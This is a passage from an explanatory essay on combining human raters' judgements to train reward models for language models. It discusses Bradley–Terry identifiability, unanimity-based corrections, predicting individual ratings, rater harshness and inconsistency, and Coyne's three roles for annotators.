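Anonymous comparisons are not always enough to determine which of two options has the higher average reward. In one invented population, three quarters of the raters choose X over Y 65% of the time, and the rest choose X 5% of the time. In another, three quarters choose X 35% of the time, and the rest choose X 95% of the time. X wins half of the choices in both populations, so the anonymous data are the same. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward for Y is 0.27 higher than for X in the first population and 0.27 lower in the second, so no method can give the right answer for both from these data.

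Knowing which choices came from the same rater helps reveal how raters differ. If each person answers the question twice, independently, about 32% of either population choose X both times, compared with 25% if everyone were alike. This difference is evidence that raters disagree, but it doesn't distinguish the two populations. Three answers from each person do, because about 21% of the first population and 25% of the second choose X every time.

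Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same rater to estimate how much people disagree, and they correct DPO accordingly. The correction is only approximate. If raters of every type judge each pair of outputs, an exact method exists. Let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be X's lead over Y in each rater's rewards. A single rater's odds of choosing X are exp(*g*) to 1, and independent odds multiply, so

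chance that all choose X / chance that all choose Y = exp(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

Unanimous choices therefore reveal the total. Four raters in the proportions of the first population unanimously choose Y about three times as often as X. But they all agree only about 5% of the time, and the method discards the other choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any method that trains the language model directly must also discard choices that aren't unanimous if it is to find the best average reliably.

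They tested the exact method on simulated raters, some of whom liked long responses, some short and some medium. A reward model trained on unanimous choices matched the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. To avoid wasting so much data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type of rater and averaging the results.

All these calculations measure reward in a unit derived from how inconsistently people choose. The formula assumes that everyone with the same gap in reward chooses equally reliably, so it treats a rater who picks X 95% of the time as caring more than one who picks it 65% of the time. But the first rater may only be paying more attention. Edgeworth's proposal to count the smallest differences that a person can notice had a similar weakness. Under the formula's assumption, choices determine the size of each rater's gaps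 but not the zero point. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted sums are then the only rules that give a definite answer, much as d'Aspremont and Gevers had found for utilities.

### Predicting every person's ratings

Conitzer and colleagues propose keeping raters separate until an explicit final step. A model would learn to predict the rating that a person with given characteristics would give to any output. Developers would then list the characteristics of *N* people who represent everyone the system affects, predict a rating from each, and calculate

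reward of an output = *W*(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

where the *r*'s are the *N* predicted ratings and *W* is a rule such as the average or the minimum. This has real advantages. People can see and debate the rule, and a group that supplied few of the original judgements can still receive its proper weight. The feedback could also take almost any form, including comparisons, imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9", and written comments. Another model would convert it into numbers that fit what the person said.

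That conversion implicitly assumes that different people's ratings are comparable. Suppose A, B and C are the only outputs, and the system reproduces the original scores of P, Q and R perfectly. With *W* as the average, A wins. If the system instead stretches each person's three ratings to run from 0 to 10, B wins. Both sets of numbers preserve the order of each person's ratings and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so better prediction can't determine which set to use. If *W* is the minimum, the ratings need level comparability instead.

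Conitzer and colleagues consider raters who exaggerate, using the same scores of 3, 6 and 6 that illustrated the median earlier, but their proposal doesn't specify what gives the predicted ratings a common unit. Boutilier's condition, that everyone has the same best and worst outcomes, would provide one, but it is hard to see what those outcomes would be for a question about abortion.

### Learning who is harsh

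Kagrecha's team tested whether software can at least learn raters' habits from their past answers. Thirty-nine crowdworkers from Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives during holidays. The researchers used answers from some of the workers to predict how the answers of 19 others would be distributed.

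The researchers compared two prediction methods. Regularised averaging moves the distribution of the available answers part of the way towards the typical distribution for all questions. The learned method uses a neural network trained on other questions. They also merged the original answers into five categories and into two, to see whether finer scales made a difference.

| Scale | Reduction in raters needed to match averaging |
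|---|---|
| 11 points | 54% |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 2 points | almost none (about 17 instead of 18) |

Averaging ignores who gave each answer. It estimates how many people would answer −2 or lower only by counting the raters who did. A network can learn that a particular rater is usually harsh, so a −2 from that person suggests that others will be more positive. Answers on a two-point scale give little information about how harsh a rater is.

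This is good evidence that finer scores contain something worth modelling, but it doesn't solve the problem of units. The network predicts what other people will write, so if a whole population avoids the ends of the scale, its predictions will too. Some of the gain may also come from learning which raters have unusual opinions rather than how they use the scale.

Kagrecha and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but they estimate how much their method might reduce the number of answers needed for one. With 10,000 questions, averaging 20 answers per question on a five-point scale takes 200,000 answers. The learned method would need 160,000, including those used to train the network.

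Learning a rater's habits also assumes that those habits are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One PRISM participant gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

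Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings of similar prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 36% of the pairs they examined in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.)

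Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the group's verdicts more permissive. Differences in scale use could explain part of this, because the 15-point threshold for inconsistency is in raw points. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely count as inconsistent and will also have a very high average. A rater who uses the whole scale can cross the threshold much more easily. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

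### What an annotator's score stands for

Whether developers should exclude such raters, or rescale anyone's scores, depends on why they asked for ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne uses these roles to determine how to select, instruct and check annotators and how to combine their answers, but the roles also have fairly clear implications for correcting scores.

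If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, any correction that brings their scores closer to what the designers would have given is legitimate. For example, if the designers score some outputs themselves and find that a rater is 2 points too harsh, they can add 2 points to that rater's scores. OpenAI's researchers gave annotators this role in 2022. They said they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

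When ratings are evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, developers can make similar corrections, but with the truth as the standard. They can calibrate raters against answers that experts have checked, and give more weight to those who are usually right. Consistency alone doesn't justify extra weight, because a rater can be consistently wrong.

When developers are measuring a community's opinion, for instance about whether some song lyrics are offensive, harshness may be part of what they want to measure. A correction is legitimate if it removes differences in how raters use the scale but keeps their differences in opinion, which is what anchoring vignettes aim to do. Excluding inconsistent raters is riskier, since people without settled views belong to the community too. In PluriHarms, excluding them would have produced an estimate of public opinion that leaned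 towards the stricter half.

When annotators have the authority to decide a question, their scores are votes. Coyne recommends giving them this authority on politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. Raising one person's score because software classified that person as harsh would resemble tampering with a ballot. Morreau made the same objection to correcting grades in elections. A rule that is announced in advance and applies to everyone equally is easier to defend. The rule could stretch every rater's scores to the same range, as a policy of giving raters equal influence, or take the median score to limit the effect of exaggeration.

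Annotators often can't tell whose standards to apply. OpenAI's 2022 instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether to judge this by the company's standards, the public's or their own. If two raters interpret the instructions differently, their scores measure different things, and no rescaling will make them comparable.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements of style, accuracy, offensiveness and other qualities separately, each from suitable annotators, which would make each score easier to interpret. Developers would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against offensiveness, but Coyne points out that any single reward already includes such a decision.
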